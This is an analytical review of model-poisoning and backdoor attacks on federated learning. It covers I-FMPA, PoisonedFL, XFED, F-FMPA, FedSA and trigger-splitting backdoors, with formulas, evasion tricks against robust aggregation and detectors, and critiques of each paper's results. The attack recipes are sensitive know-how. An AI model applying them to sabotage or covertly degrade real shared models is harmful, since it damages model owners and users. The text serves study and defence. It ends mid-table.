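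Filtering can do harm even when nobody is attacking. Suppose five clients train a detector and only one has pictures of bicycles. For a parameter that matters only for bicycles, four clients send 0 and the fifth sends 2. The average is 0.4, so the detector gradually learns about bicycles. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum's choice are all 0, so with any of these rules the detector learns nothing about bicycles. They exclude the fifth client's value because it is an outlier, and they can't distinguish a useful outlier from a malicious one.

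In the mimic attack, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues include in their benchmark, every malicious client copies the update of one honest client, so the server gives that client's data too much weight. The attacker needs to see the update it copies, but no filter can tell the copies from the original by their values. A server could look for identical updates, though an attacker could presumably avoid detection by adding a little random noise.

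DnC's guarantee also requires clients to have similar data. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tested uneven data using FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters. They report a substantial advantage over earlier rules there only for the case where the attacker couldn't see the honest updates.

Newer work often keeps the same restriction. Shome and Eiers (2026), in *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning*, look for malicious updates by checking how the updates change under compression, but they too assume an honest majority and test only clients whose data come from the same distribution.

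## How can a few clients ruin the shared model?

Malicious clients can do great damage to the shared model by working out which ordinary-looking update would do the most harm, then sending it. Zhang and colleagues used this idea to build I-FMPA, the indiscriminate form of their Flexible Model Poisoning attack. It aims for denial of service by reducing the model's accuracy on all kinds of input. The attacker sees only the global models that the server broadcasts and the data on the clients it controls.

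Most earlier attacks, such as Min-Max and Min-Sum, fix a direction first and then search only for the step length. Zhang, Liu and colleagues' benchmark lists the usual directions for these two attacks: the negative of the average honest update, of that average's signs, or of the honest updates' standard deviation. Zhang and colleagues object that choosing a direction in advance doesn't guarantee an effective attack.

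Suppose a model has 100 parameters and only one of them affects its errors. A step of length 1 moves that parameter by 0.1 if it changes all the parameters equally, but by 1 if it changes only that parameter. I-FMPA therefore searches for a bad model close to the honest one and uses it to set the direction of the step.

### Predicting the next global model

The search needs a starting point, ideally the global model that the server would produce this round without an attack. I-FMPA estimates it from past global models by double exponential smoothing, a standard method for forecasting a series with a trend. For each parameter, the attacker keeps a running average s′ of the broadcast values g, and a running average s″ of s′:

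s′ = αg + (1 − α) × previous s′

s″ = αs′ + (1 − α) × previous s″

forecast = [(2 − α)s′ − s″]/(1 − α)

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the latest value. When a parameter keeps rising, s″ lags behind s′, and the formula uses the gap between them to project the rise forward. With α = 0.5, the forecast is 3s′ − 2s″. The table shows one parameter that starts at 10 and rises by 2 each round.

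| Round | Broadcast value | s′ | s″ | Forecast for the next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 12 | 11 | 10.5 | 12 |
| 2 | 14 | 12.5 | 11.5 | 14.5 |
| 3 | 16 | 14.25 | 12.875 | 17 |

If the parameter reaches 18 in the next round, the forecast will be off by 1, while reusing the last value would be off by 2.

Zhang and colleagues compared the forecast with two simpler starting points. Reusing the last global model always gave a weak attack. Averaging models that the attacker's own clients had trained honestly had no advantage when the attacker had few clients. The forecast gave the most stable results.

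Once the attack starts, though, the broadcast models already contain its effects, so the forecast predicts where the poisoned training is heading rather than where honest training would have gone. This flaw may not hurt the attacker much, because the honest clients also start each round from the poisoned model.

### Finding a nearby model that fails

From the forecast, the attacker trains a malicious model on its own clients' data. For each example, the loss is

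max(0, probability of the true class − highest probability of any wrong class)

If the model gives a picture of a cat a "cat" probability of 0.7 and a "dog" probability of 0.2, the loss is the difference, 0.5. Once a wrong class has the highest probability, the loss is zero, so training can concentrate on the examples the model still gets right. A second term penalises distance from the forecast, which keeps the result as close as possible to the honest model. Zhang and colleagues borrowed this formulation from attacks that alter a picture to fool a fixed model, and applied it to the model's parameters instead.

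The attacker stops when the model's accuracy on some held-out data falls to that of random guessing, which is 10 per cent for ten classes. The malicious update is the difference between this model and the current global model.

The attacker then limits how far the malicious update can be from the forecast update. Each malicious client also trains honestly, and the limit is the largest distance between any of these honest updates and the forecast. If three clients' honest updates are 4, 5 and 6 away from the forecast and the malicious update is 15 away, the attacker scales its deviation down to 6. All the malicious clients then send this same update.

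The global model won't necessarily fall to 10 per cent accuracy, because shrinking the update moves the malicious model back towards the honest one, and the server then combines that update with those from a large majority of honest clients.

### How much does the "certified radius" guarantee?

Zhang and colleagues call the distance limit a certified radius and offer a proof that it protects the attacker. They argue that at least one honest update must lie further from the average than the malicious ones do, so a defence that removes outliers is more likely to remove the honest update.

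The proof defines the radius using every client's update and their true average, but the attacker must estimate it from only its own clients and a forecast. If those clients hold unusual data, the estimate may be too large and the malicious updates may stand out.

One honest outlier is also too few to protect the malicious updates. Suppose 20 of 100 clients are malicious, and the server removes the 20 updates furthest from the average. If only one honest update lies further out than the malicious ones, the server might remove it and 19 of the 20 malicious updates. The attacker needs many honest updates beyond the radius, which the proof doesn't guarantee.

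Many rules, including the median and AFA, don't measure distance from the average. DnC searches for a direction in which the updates vary unusually widely, and twenty identical displaced updates can create such a direction.

Identical updates help an attacker get past Krum, but a server can also search for them. Xie and colleagues tested this defence on their own attack, PoisonedFL, which also sends identical updates. The server identified the malicious clients accurately until the attacker added random noise. With noise about 1.2 times as long as the update, detection failed and the attack still worked. Adding this noise would probably weaken I-FMPA more, since it would use up a large part of that attack's distance limit.

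The radius is therefore a sensible rule of thumb for staying inconspicuous, and the case for I-FMPA rests on the experiments.

### Large losses, but short of random guessing

In the main tests, 20 per cent of clients were malicious. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 before and during the attack, and the attack impact on three datasets. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and EMNIST adds letters. Clients had similar data except in the EMNIST tests.

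| Rule | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 impact | MNIST impact | EMNIST impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 67.4 → 29.6% | 56.1% | 19.4% | 36.9% |
| Multi-Krum | 84.5 → 39.4% | 53.4% | 21.1% | 64.0% |
| Bulyan | 83.8 → 35.0% | 58.3% | 10.6% | 25.8% |
| Median | 80.6 → 39.2% | 51.4% | 6.0% | 36.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 84.2 → 35.5% | 57.8% | 13.6% | 23.6% |
| Centred clipping | 83.9 → 55.8% | 33.5% | 5.8% | 25.5% |
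| AFA | 82.6 → 42.4% | 48.7% | 8.6% | 48.4% |
| DnC | 84.2 → 75.9% | 9.8% | 2.2% | 19.5% |

A CIFAR-10 classifier with 39 per cent accuracy is useless for most purposes, although the attacker aimed to reduce it to the 10 per cent expected from random guessing. With DnC, the model stayed usable. On MNIST, even the largest loss left accuracy at 76 per cent. The term "denial of service" fairly describes most of the CIFAR-10 results but overstates the damage in most of the MNIST ones.

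I-FMPA did the most damage in 20 of the 24 combinations of rule and dataset. Min-Sum did more damage against the median rule on CIFAR-10, with an impact of 56.7 per cent. Zhang and colleagues report that I-FMPA's average impact was 2.4 to 3.5 times that of four other attacks, but those four exclude its closest rivals, Min-Max and Min-Sum. Averaged over the 24 combinations, the impact was 30.7 per cent for I-FMPA and about 22.5 per cent for each of these two, so searching for the direction increased the impact by about a third.

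*Performance Guaranteed Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) objects that flexible poisoning needs a large proportion of malicious clients, which makes it easy for robust rules to detect. A fifth of all clients is a large proportion, but even then most of the rules in these tests failed to stop the attack. Only the results for DnC came close to supporting the claim that robust rules can easily detect it.

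Every attack became weaker when the server picked a random group of clients each round, although I-FMPA remained the strongest. Zhang and colleagues explain that the attacker can't corrupt the model consistently if its clients take part only occasionally. Xie and colleagues found almost no such effect, whether 1 per cent or all of the clients took part in each round. This may be because their training on that dataset was set to run for 6,000 rounds, long enough for the attacker's share to even out.

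### Pushing the same way in every round

The central idea of PoisonedFL is to keep the direction of the attack consistent from round to round. To measure how far earlier attacks reverse their own changes, Xie and colleagues trained a digit classifier with the trimmed mean and measured the share of parameters that the attacker pushed in the opposite direction from the previous round. For Fang and colleagues' attack, this share was about 10 per cent during roughly the first 1,000 rounds, when the model's error rate was high. It later rose above 40 per cent, and the model recovered.

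Malicious clients can move the shared model further by pushing in the same direction every round. If a filter lets through a push of 0.1 per round, 100 pushes in the same direction move a parameter by 10, while 100 pushes with random signs typically move it by only about 1.

PoisonedFL chooses a random sign for every parameter at the start and never changes it. Together, these signs set the direction in which the attack pushes the model. A model that moves far enough in a random direction loses its accuracy, so the attacker doesn't need to find an especially harmful one. The attacker therefore needs no training data or genuine clients, only fake clients that receive the global model.

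The attacker adjusts the size of its push each round. It subtracts an estimate of its own contribution from the last change in the global model, and uses the remainder to judge how large honest clients' changes are for each parameter. It then scales its push in proportion to the length of the last global change, starting at eight times that length.

To find out whether the server is filtering out its updates, the attacker checks how the global model has moved over the past 50 rounds. In a model with 10,000 parameters, about 5,000 would move in the attacker's direction by chance. A count of 5,117 or more would occur by chance less than 1 per cent of the time, so the attacker takes it as a sign that the attack is working. If the count is lower, the attacker cuts the scaling factor by 30 per cent to make its updates less conspicuous.

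Xie and colleagues tested the attack with 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones, so a sixth of all clients were fake, although they give the figure as 20 per cent. Across five datasets and nine aggregation methods, the attack reduced the model to nearly random guessing or worse in 29 of 45 cases. On MNIST with Multi-Krum, it raised the error rate from 2.1 to 75.3 per cent, while none of the seven older attacks pushed it above 6.8 per cent. The attack was weakest on a dataset of shopping records with FLAME, a defence that groups clients' models by direction, where the error rate rose from 12.3 to 28.1 per cent.

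A fixed direction could also expose the fake clients, because honest clients' updates change sign from round to round and a server could count the changes. But when the attacker reversed about 8 per cent of its signs at random each round, detection accuracy fell to zero and the model still failed.

Fake clients are plausible when anyone with a phone can join. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the attack is harder in cross-silo learning, where the clients are a few verified institutions such as banks and hospitals.

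### Attackers who never communicate

I-FMPA pools data from all the malicious clients, and PoisonedFL coordinates its fake ones. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, point out that such coordination is demanding with genuine devices. An attacker who needs 20 per cent of a million phones must control 200,000 of them and keep them in contact through a network that a firewall might detect. Their attack, XFED, needs no such network because malware on each device builds its own malicious update from that device's data and the global models it has received.

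Each infected client computes an honest update, then adds a push in the opposite direction. If the honest update has length 3 and the push has length 5, the client sends an update of length 2 that points backwards. XFED thus returns to a fixed direction, an approach Zhang and colleagues had criticised, and focuses on choosing the length.

An attacker controlling a single client can't see how much honest updates differ, so it estimates this from recent changes in the global model. For each parameter, it takes the median of the last eight changes and adds four times their typical deviation from that median. It uses the length of the resulting vector as the length of its push. Averaging cancels some of the differences between clients, so the global changes may understate the true spread, but this error would make the push smaller and less conspicuous.

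The formulas are less clear than the description. They define the quantity to be reversed as the client's whole trained model rather than its change from the global model. If the formulas are taken literally, the stronger version of the attack would shrink all the parameters towards zero rather than undo what the client has learned.

Mouri and colleagues report damage in percentage points of accuracy, so their figures aren't directly comparable with attack impact. The table converts the CIFAR-10 results for three attacks into accuracy before and after the attack. Each row comes from the paper that introduced that attack.

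| Attack | Multi-Krum | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FMPA | 84.5 → 39.4% | 80.6 → 39.2% | 84.2 → 35.5% |
| PoisonedFL | 65.3 → 10.0% | 65.5 → 10.0% | 65.3 → 10.0% |
| XFED | 81.6 → 59.6% | 82.4 → 56.3% | 80.4 → 29.2% |

The table doesn't rank the attacks, because the networks, numbers of clients and length of training differed. Length of training seems to matter a great deal. PoisonedFL ran for up to 10,000 rounds on CIFAR-10 in its original tests. When Mouri and colleagues ran it with 50 clients for 255 rounds, Multi-Krum lost only 3.5 points, though the median still lost 38.2 and the trimmed mean 50.9. They attribute the attack's weaker results to sensitivity to its settings and a poor fit with small groups of clients. PoisonedFL works by accumulating small pushes, so having about a fortieth as many rounds would also weaken it.

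XFED was most effective against defences that accept or reject whole updates. Against FLAME, it cut CIFAR-10 accuracy from 84.3 to 16.7 per cent. Mouri and colleagues explain that such defences look for outliers, which XFED avoids producing, while rules that work on each parameter separately still remove part of its update. On CIFAR-10, both PoisonedFL and Fang and colleagues' attack did more damage than XFED against the median, so Mouri and colleagues are too generous in stating that XFED beats the other attacks in almost all cases. XFED also reduced accuracy by only 8.8 points against FLTrust, in which the server compares updates with one computed from its own trusted data.

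Neither Xie and colleagues nor Mouri and colleagues compared their attacks with I-FMPA or tested them against DnC, the rule that had resisted I-FMPA best. It is therefore unclear whether persistence or independence would defeat DnC.

### When clients add noise for privacy

Some federated systems use local differential privacy, in which each client adds random noise to its report before sending it, so that the server learns little about any single training example. The parameter ε measures this protection. Changing one example can make any particular report at most e^ε times as likely, which is about 2.1 times for ε = 0.75. The noise also makes honest reports more varied, so malicious ones are harder to detect.

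Wang, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy*, tested three such systems with 20 clients. In their simplest attack, a malicious client trains its model to make more errors, then adds the required noise like everyone else. With two malicious clients and plain averaging, this raised the error rate on CIFAR-10 from 36.8 to 60.6 per cent in one system. When the malicious clients skipped the noise, the error rate reached 90 per cent, the level of random guessing.

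Multi-Krum mostly stopped these simple attacks. With three malicious clients on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the error rate rose from 22.4 per cent to at most 30.6 per cent. Wang and colleagues therefore built an adaptive attack that fits the malicious update to the server's rule for combining updates. Against Multi-Krum, the malicious update stays as close to the centre of the honest updates as the nearest honest one. Against the trimmed mean, it keeps every parameter within the range that the server won't trim. In the two systems that add noise during training, the adaptive attack on Multi-Krum pushed the error rate above 60 per cent with three malicious clients out of 20, and close to 80 per cent with four.

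This attacker is much better informed than the one in I-FMPA. It knows the rule and intercepts every honest client's report on the way to the server, which ordinary encryption should prevent. The results show how far a well-informed attacker can exploit the noise, but they don't show that an attacker who sees only the broadcast models could exploit it equally well.

Most of these tests also used weak privacy protection. The two systems that add noise during training used ε = 13 on the simpler datasets, which allows a change in the protected data to alter the probability of an outcome by a factor of about 440,000, and ε = 85 on CIFAR-10. When Wang and colleagues strengthened the protection to ε = 0.75, one or two malicious clients out of 20 were enough for a highly effective attack, even with robust aggregation rules. Some of that damage may come from the noise, since it lowers accuracy even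 without an attacker.

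## How can a poisoner set a model's accuracy to a chosen level?

A poisoner can hold a shared model at a chosen accuracy by preparing a slightly worse model and then calculating the update that will make the server's average match that model. Zhang and colleagues do this in F-FMPA, the fine-grained form of their attack.

The imagined attacker is a commercial rival that infiltrates a competitor's training and lowers the model's accuracy by a few points. The competitor's engineers would investigate if the model collapsed, but they have little reason to if it levels off at 80 per cent instead of 85, because they don't know what accuracy the clients' data could have produced.

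*Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (2023) gives this motive some theoretical support. It models competing firms that train together, where each firm gains when its own model is good and its competitors' models are bad. In this game, firms often do best by manipulating their updates so strongly that the collaboration becomes useless. The paper also proposes mechanisms that reward honesty, but these would probably do little to deter a rival that has hijacked other people's phones and doesn't want the joint model.

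### Solving the average for one unknown

As in I-FMPA, the attacker forecasts the next global model and trains it to make errors, but stops when the model's accuracy on the attacker's held-out data falls to the target, say 80 per cent. The attacker also drops I-FMPA's limit on how far the update can be from the forecast. Early in training, the forecast model is already below the target, so the attacker stops after a single batch and changes very little.

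The next step is to find the update that produces the prepared model. Suppose there are N clients, m of them malicious, and the server multiplies the average update by a learning rate η before adding it to the global model g. Write u for the average update the malicious clients would send if they were honest, and H for the sum of everyone else's updates. Without an attack, the next model is

h = g + (η/N)(m·u + H)

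To land on the prepared model p instead, each malicious client sends u′, chosen so that

p = g + (η/N)(m·u′ + H)

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes both g and H, which leaves

u′ = u + (N/(ηm))(p − h)

The attacker therefore doesn't need the honest clients' updates, only the model h that honest training would have produced, and it uses the forecast for that. (The paper prints h − p, because its server subtracts updates.)

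With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and a learning rate of 1, the scaling factor N/(ηm) is 100/20 = 5. The malicious clients supply a fifth of the average, so they have to multiply the change they want by 5. A single malicious client would have to multiply it by 100.

For example, if a parameter is now 10 and every client sends an update of 0.5, it rises to 10.5. To get 10.3 instead, the malicious clients send 0.5 + 5 × (10.3 − 10.5) = −0.5. The average update is then 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3, which brings the parameter to 10.3.

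In the published instructions, the attacker skips the part of the algorithm in which its clients train honestly, but the formula needs the result of that training, u. The attacker presumably still does the training or uses the forecast change in place of u.

### The older attack behind the formula

The scaling comes from model replacement, a method that *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) used to plant backdoors. The attacker controls one client in a round and multiplies that client's change by N/η, the same factor with m = 1.

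The backdoor attack relies on the assumption that the other clients' updates roughly cancel once the model has nearly converged. The attacker can then measure the change from the current global model, without a forecast. The attack works best late in training and needs only a single round to plant the backdoor, whereas F-FMPA has to keep countering the honest clients' improvements.

In both attacks, an attacker who doesn't know the correct scaling factor can raise the factor each round and check the effect. An accurate factor matters more for precise control than for planting a backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that a backdoor still worked well when the factor was too small, but F-FMPA makes only half the intended change to the parameters when the factor is half the correct value.

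### How close did the model come to the target?

Zhang and colleagues tested F-FMPA on CIFAR-10 with 20 per cent of clients malicious. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between the intended and actual drops in accuracy.

| Rule | Intended drop 2.5 | Intended drop 5 | Intended drop 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| Norm bounding | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
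| Multi-Krum | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| AFA | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Centred clipping | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Bulyan | 0.34 | 0.74 | 1.45 |
| Median | 0.50 | 1.39 | 2.17 |
| DnC | 0.58 | 1.21 | 3.29 |

The attack missed its target accuracy by less than one point in 22 of the 27 cases. One point is a lenient margin for the smallest target, since an attack that did nothing would miss it by only 2.5 points. But the largest error for that target was 0.58 points, so the attacker did control the accuracy.

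The attacker controlled accuracy best under plain averaging, the rule for which the formula is exact. Multi-Krum averages only the updates it keeps. If it kept 80 of 100 updates, including all 20 malicious ones, the correct factor would be 4, and using plain averaging's factor of 5 would make the change a quarter too large. The median doesn't respond in proportion to a malicious value, which may explain its larger errors. Under DnC, the attack missed the 10-point target by about a third of the intended drop.

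### Why exaggerated updates can pass a length limit

Norm bounding shortens any update above a set length. Multiplying by five doesn't always trigger it, because the factor applies only to the difference between the prepared model and the forecast. Suppose the limit is 2 and an honest update has length 1. A difference of 0.2 grows to 1, so the whole update is at most 2 long and passes unchanged. A difference of 1 grows to 5, so the whole update is at least 4 long and the server shortens it by at least half.

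*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes an attacker who deliberately stays within the server's norm limit. If the limit is M and the scaling factor is β, the attacker keeps the change below M/β during training, so it still fits after scaling. F-FMPA has no such hard limit, but it penalizes distance during training and relies on small drops in accuracy needing only small changes. The errors of 0.31 to 0.62 points under norm bounding suggest that the server shortened few updates by much, though Zhang and colleagues don't report the lengths.

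### When the forecast is wrong

If the attacker's forecast is wrong, the final parameter misses the prepared value by the size of the forecast error, not by that error times the scaling factor. Suppose the attacker in the earlier example forecasts 10.6 instead of 10.5 and prepares a model with 10.4. The difference is still −0.2, so the malicious clients still send −0.5 and the parameter still ends up at 10.3, which is 0.1 below the prepared value.

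In general, the server's model ends up at the honest result plus the attacker's intended change. Its accuracy will be close to the target if that change harms the real model about as much as the forecast one, which is likely when the two are similar.

A lasting bias in the forecast is harder to avoid. After the attack has held the model still for several rounds, past models show no trend, so the forecast predicts no change. But honest clients' updates still push accuracy up, so it could gradually rise above the target before the attacker reacts.

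### Steering by feedback

*Performance Guaranteed Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, by Pan, Zhang and colleagues, argues that F-FMPA can't guarantee that the model will converge to the target. Their attack, FedSA (2025), uses sliding mode control, an engineering method for steering systems that are hard to model exactly. The method sets a rule for how the error should shrink, then applies a strong correction whenever the error departs from that rule.

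The attacker first obtains a reference model r with reduced accuracy, for instance by stopping training early. The error is e = r − g for each parameter, and the attacker wants it to follow the rule

rate of change of e = −ke − C

When C = 0, the error shrinks exponentially, faster for larger k. For example, if r is 10, k is 0.5 and the global parameter g starts at 12, g reaches 10.74 after two rounds and 10.04 after eight. With any other C, g settles at r + C/k, so the attacker can change the target by changing C, without preparing another model.

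A quantity s adds up all departures from the rule over time, starting from a chosen constant. The sliding surface is the condition s = 0, and while the system stays on it, the error follows the rule. To get there, the attacker changes the malicious models at the rate

(1/influence) × (ke + C + a·sign(s) − honest movement)

Influence is how far the global model moves when the malicious models move by one unit, and honest movement is the part of the change that comes from the other clients. The constant a sets the strength of the correction, and sign(s) is +1, −1 or 0. Under plain averaging with 5 malicious clients among 50, influence is 0.1, so the first term is 10, which is the same as F-FMPA's scaling factor.

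Putting this control law into the equations gives

rate of change of s = −a·sign(s)

so s moves towards zero at a constant speed. If it starts at 2 and a is 0.5, it gets there after 4 units of time. Pan and colleagues therefore prove that the system reaches the surface in finite time and that the error then converges exponentially.

### What the guarantee assumes

FedSA's proof requires the malicious models' influence to vary continuously and, because the control law divides by it, to be nonzero. A median doesn't change when a value away from the middle moves slightly, and Krum can switch abruptly from one client's update to another's. The proof therefore doesn't cover such aggregation rules, although FedSA may still work on them.

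The control law also uses the honest clients' movement, which the attacker can't see. Pan and colleagues estimate the influence from successive rounds. They also offer a simpler law that drops the honest movement and uses a very large value of a, which in theory overpowers the honest clients. But training happens in separate rounds, so a strong correction can overshoot and send the model back and forth across the target.

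The proof is about the global model's parameters rather than its accuracy. If the global model reaches the reference model, the two have the same accuracy. For other accuracy targets, the attacker adjusts C, but the theorem doesn't give the accuracy that a particular C will produce.

### FedSA and F-FMPA side by side

Pan and colleagues compared the two attacks with 50 clients, five of them malicious. The table gives the final accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the model reached 64 to 67 per cent without an attack.

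| Rule | Target 55%: F-FMPA | Target 55%: FedSA | Target 50%: F-FMPA | Target 50%: FedSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 58.5 | 56.4 | 57.7 | 50.9 |
| Median | 51.2 | 51.5 | 48.7 | 51.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 43.1 | 52.5 | 53.2 | 50.7 |
| Norm bounding | 58.3 | 56.4 | 56.0 | 50.3 |
| Bulyan | 48.8 | 53.7 | 59.0 | 49.8 |
| Multi-Krum | 51.1 | 54.9 | 62.5 | 50.5 |
| FLTrust | 34.5 | 55.2 | 52.3 | 51.9 |
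| Centred clipping | 59.4 | 55.7 | 44.0 | 50.4 |
| DnC | 51.4 | 53.1 | 52.4 | 51.5 |

FedSA missed the 55 per cent accuracy target by an average of 1.4 points, and F-FMPA missed it by 6.8. For the 50 per cent target, the average misses were 0.8 and 5.6 points. Under DnC, F-FMPA produced about 51 per cent accuracy whether the target was 60, 55 or 50, so it had no real control over accuracy there.

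FedSA was less precise on MNIST. With median aggregation and a target accuracy of 80 per cent, it left the model at 69.7 per cent. A miss that large would undermine a covert attack.

The poor results for F-FMPA are hard to reconcile with its original tests. Under plain averaging, it missed its target by 3.5 and 7.7 points, compared with 0.43 in the original tests for a drop of similar size. Pan and colleagues attribute many of F-FMPA's failures to detection by robust rules, but that can't explain these misses because plain averaging detects nothing. Fewer malicious clients, a different network and different settings may have contributed. On MNIST with DnC, the model scored 99.47 per cent under F-FMPA, higher than the 97.96 it scored without an attack, which raises doubts about how well this version of F-FMPA was working.

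The paper also reports improvements of up to 5,226 times over F-FMPA. This figure appears to come from a test with a target accuracy of 0.5 per cent, which is what random guessing among 200 classes would achieve. FedSA missed that target by 0.01 percentage points, and dividing by such a small error produces a very large ratio that has little bearing on covert control.

### Control without sending numbers

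Some federated systems prevent clients from exaggerating their updates. In federated rank learning, the network's weights are random and fixed, and training only chooses which connections to use. Each client ranks the connections by importance, and the server adds up the rankings and keeps the top half. A malicious client can rank a connection first or last, but it can't give its ranking extra weight.

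*Beyond Denial-of-Service* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to control accuracy here too. Once the model reaches the target accuracy, the attack saves the model's ranking of connections. In later rounds, it estimates the honest ranking, usually from the previous global ranking, and compares it with the saved one. It ranks last the connections that honest clients would add, and ranks first those they would drop. It then reverses the order of the remaining connections on each side of the cut-off. This pushes those just outside further down and those just inside further up, so honest votes are less likely to move any across.

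With 20 per cent of clients malicious, the model's accuracy differed from the attacker's target by an average of 0.224 points across three datasets and nine aggregation methods. A simple alternative, sending random rankings whenever accuracy was above the target, had an error about 17 times as large. Methods that check updates against trusted data on the server didn't stop the attacker from controlling accuracy either.

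Some of the errors are implausibly small for a real attacker. For an 80 per cent target on CIFAR-10, most were 0.03 percentage points or less. A fifth of the clients would hold about 10,000 pictures, and measuring 80 per cent accuracy on that many pictures has a standard error of about 0.4 points. The attacker in the experiments probably measured accuracy on the same test pictures the researchers used to score the attack.

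The results with 1 per cent of clients malicious are also surprising. The error for a 70 per cent target was only 0.68 points, although a random group of 25 from 1,000 clients would usually contain no malicious client. Under Chen and colleagues' formula, a 1 per cent share of malicious clients can move only about 1 per cent of the connections across the cut-off.

All three control attacks also share a co-author, Leo Yu Zhang, so the evidence for precise control comes from overlapping groups of researchers.

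### What could a server notice?

*Shielding Collaborative Learning* (2019) points out that a server with a large labelled test set could easily spot anomalies, but that the clients hold the data. It therefore has clients test the models and gives less weight to updates that perform badly. A test set helps detect a sudden collapse in accuracy, but a small, steady loss can still look normal.

Comparing successive models has the same limitation. *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) has a random group of clients compare each new model's errors, class by class, with those of recent models, then vote on whether to accept it. In the paper's tests, this caught up to 100 per cent of backdoors, with false alarms below 5 per cent. But a control attack that holds the model steady produces no sudden change for the clients to detect, and the recent models they use for comparison are poisoned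 too.

FLDetector checks whether each client's updates are consistent from round to round, since an honest client always trains on its own data. Xie and colleagues note that malicious clients can defeat it by making their updates consistent.

The shape of the accuracy curve might reveal some attacks. Chen and colleagues' attack starts only when the model reaches the target accuracy, so accuracy climbs at its normal speed and then levels off abruptly, whereas in honest training the gains usually slow gradually. FedSA can avoid this abrupt change by approaching its target slowly.

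Disagreement between clients may be a better sign of an attack. Honest updates mostly cancel once a model has converged, but they still agree on how to improve the model when an attacker is holding it back. With 20 malicious clients among 100, each malicious client in F-FMPA has to send −4u to keep the model still, where u is the average honest update. The server would then receive similar updates from most clients even though the model had stopped changing.

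A server could also train separate models on small random groups of clients. If 20 of 100 clients were malicious, about a third of groups of five would contain none of them, and the models trained on those groups might be noticeably more accurate than the rest. The groups would need to hold similar data, or ordinary differences between clients could hide an accuracy loss of a few points.

Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Pan and colleagues report testing their attacks against these last two checks. To look for disagreement, the server must also see individual updates, which it can't do under secure aggregation, a privacy technique that reveals only their sum.

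## Can a poisoned federated model fail only on chosen objects or inputs?

A few malicious clients can make a federated model fail only on objects or inputs they choose. They can reduce its accuracy on one class, so that a detector does badly on people in every image, or plant a backdoor, so that it fails only when a trigger is in view. Both attacks have worked in experiments with little loss of accuracy elsewhere. However, most of the evidence for federated object detectors concerns attacks on a class, and research on federated backdoors has mainly used image classifiers.

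### Getting a backdoor through the average

While the attacker takes part, averaging dilutes the malicious update with honest ones, so it makes up only a tenth of the average in a round with ten equal clients. After the attacker leaves, honest training gradually overwrites the backdoor, even though no honest client has seen the trigger. The attacker can counter dilution by sending a larger update, but is then easier to detect.

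*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) states that training on triggered pictures and sending the result doesn't work in federated learning, which is why early attackers used model replacement. Newer results suggest that it sometimes can work. In *SPA*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) gave one attacker among 100 clients about ten turns in training a CIFAR-10 classifier. An ordinary backdoor succeeded 67 per cent of the time with no defence, but less than 1 per cent of the time when the server used Multi-Krum or FLAME, so in that test detection was a bigger obstacle than dilution by other clients' updates.

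*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* found that the success of backdoor attacks on a handwritten-character model depended largely on the share of attackers and the complexity of the targeted task. Limiting the length of updates and adding a little noise weakened the attacks without hurting overall accuracy.

Some early attackers tried to put the backdoor where honest training would rarely change it. Edge-case attacks use rare but natural inputs as triggers, so few honest clients have pictures that would correct the error. Neurotoxin changes parameters that honest clients seldom update. *Coward* (2025), a paper on detecting federated backdoors, describes these parameters as belonging to inactive neurons. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) uses an added attribute as the trigger instead of an obvious patch. The attribute follows the shape and shading of the subject, such as a face, and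 looks like part of a natural photograph.

### Four pieces or four attackers?

The distributed backdoor attack of 2019 splits a trigger among several clients. Each client trains on one piece, and the attacker later shows the model the whole trigger. In the original experiments, this backdoor was stronger and lasted longer than one planted by a single client using the full trigger, but the comparison was between four malicious clients and one.

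In *SoK: Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?*, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) separated the effect of adding attackers from that of splitting the trigger. Their 875 training runs included a group of four attackers who all used the full trigger. Adding attackers raised the success rate by an average of 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points, depending on the setting. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed it by −16.5 to +18.5 points when both versions were equally well tuned. Splitting helped when the pieces were in the four corners of the picture, but not in the compact layout of the original attack.

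Experiments also showed that a single piece of the trigger can activate the backdoor in a model trained on pieces. The best single piece typically worked 86 per cent as well as the full pattern, compared with 19 per cent in models trained on the full pattern. A defender who tests only the full trigger could therefore miss several pieces that work on their own.

Claims about durability are often weak. Of the 19 studies that Lian and colleagues reviewed, 12 report no results from a period when only honest clients were training. A high success rate while the attacker is still poisoning the model is weak evidence that the backdoor will last.

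### Backdoors that outlast the attacker

Zhu and colleagues measured what happens after the attacker leaves. Their attack, SPA, works on features, the internal numbers a classifier uses to choose a label. An ordinary backdoor trains the model to connect the trigger directly with a false label. SPA instead makes the features of triggered pictures resemble those of the target class, and keeps the features of clean pictures close to those in the current global model. It also computes a noise pattern for the trigger that already pushes the global model towards the target class.

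The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10 with one attacker. Chameleon and A3FL are two other attacks designed for durability.

| Attack | No defence | Multi-Krum | FLAME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoor | 67.0% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Neurotoxin | 63.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Chameleon | 48.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| A3FL | 98.9% | 96.0% | 98.6% |
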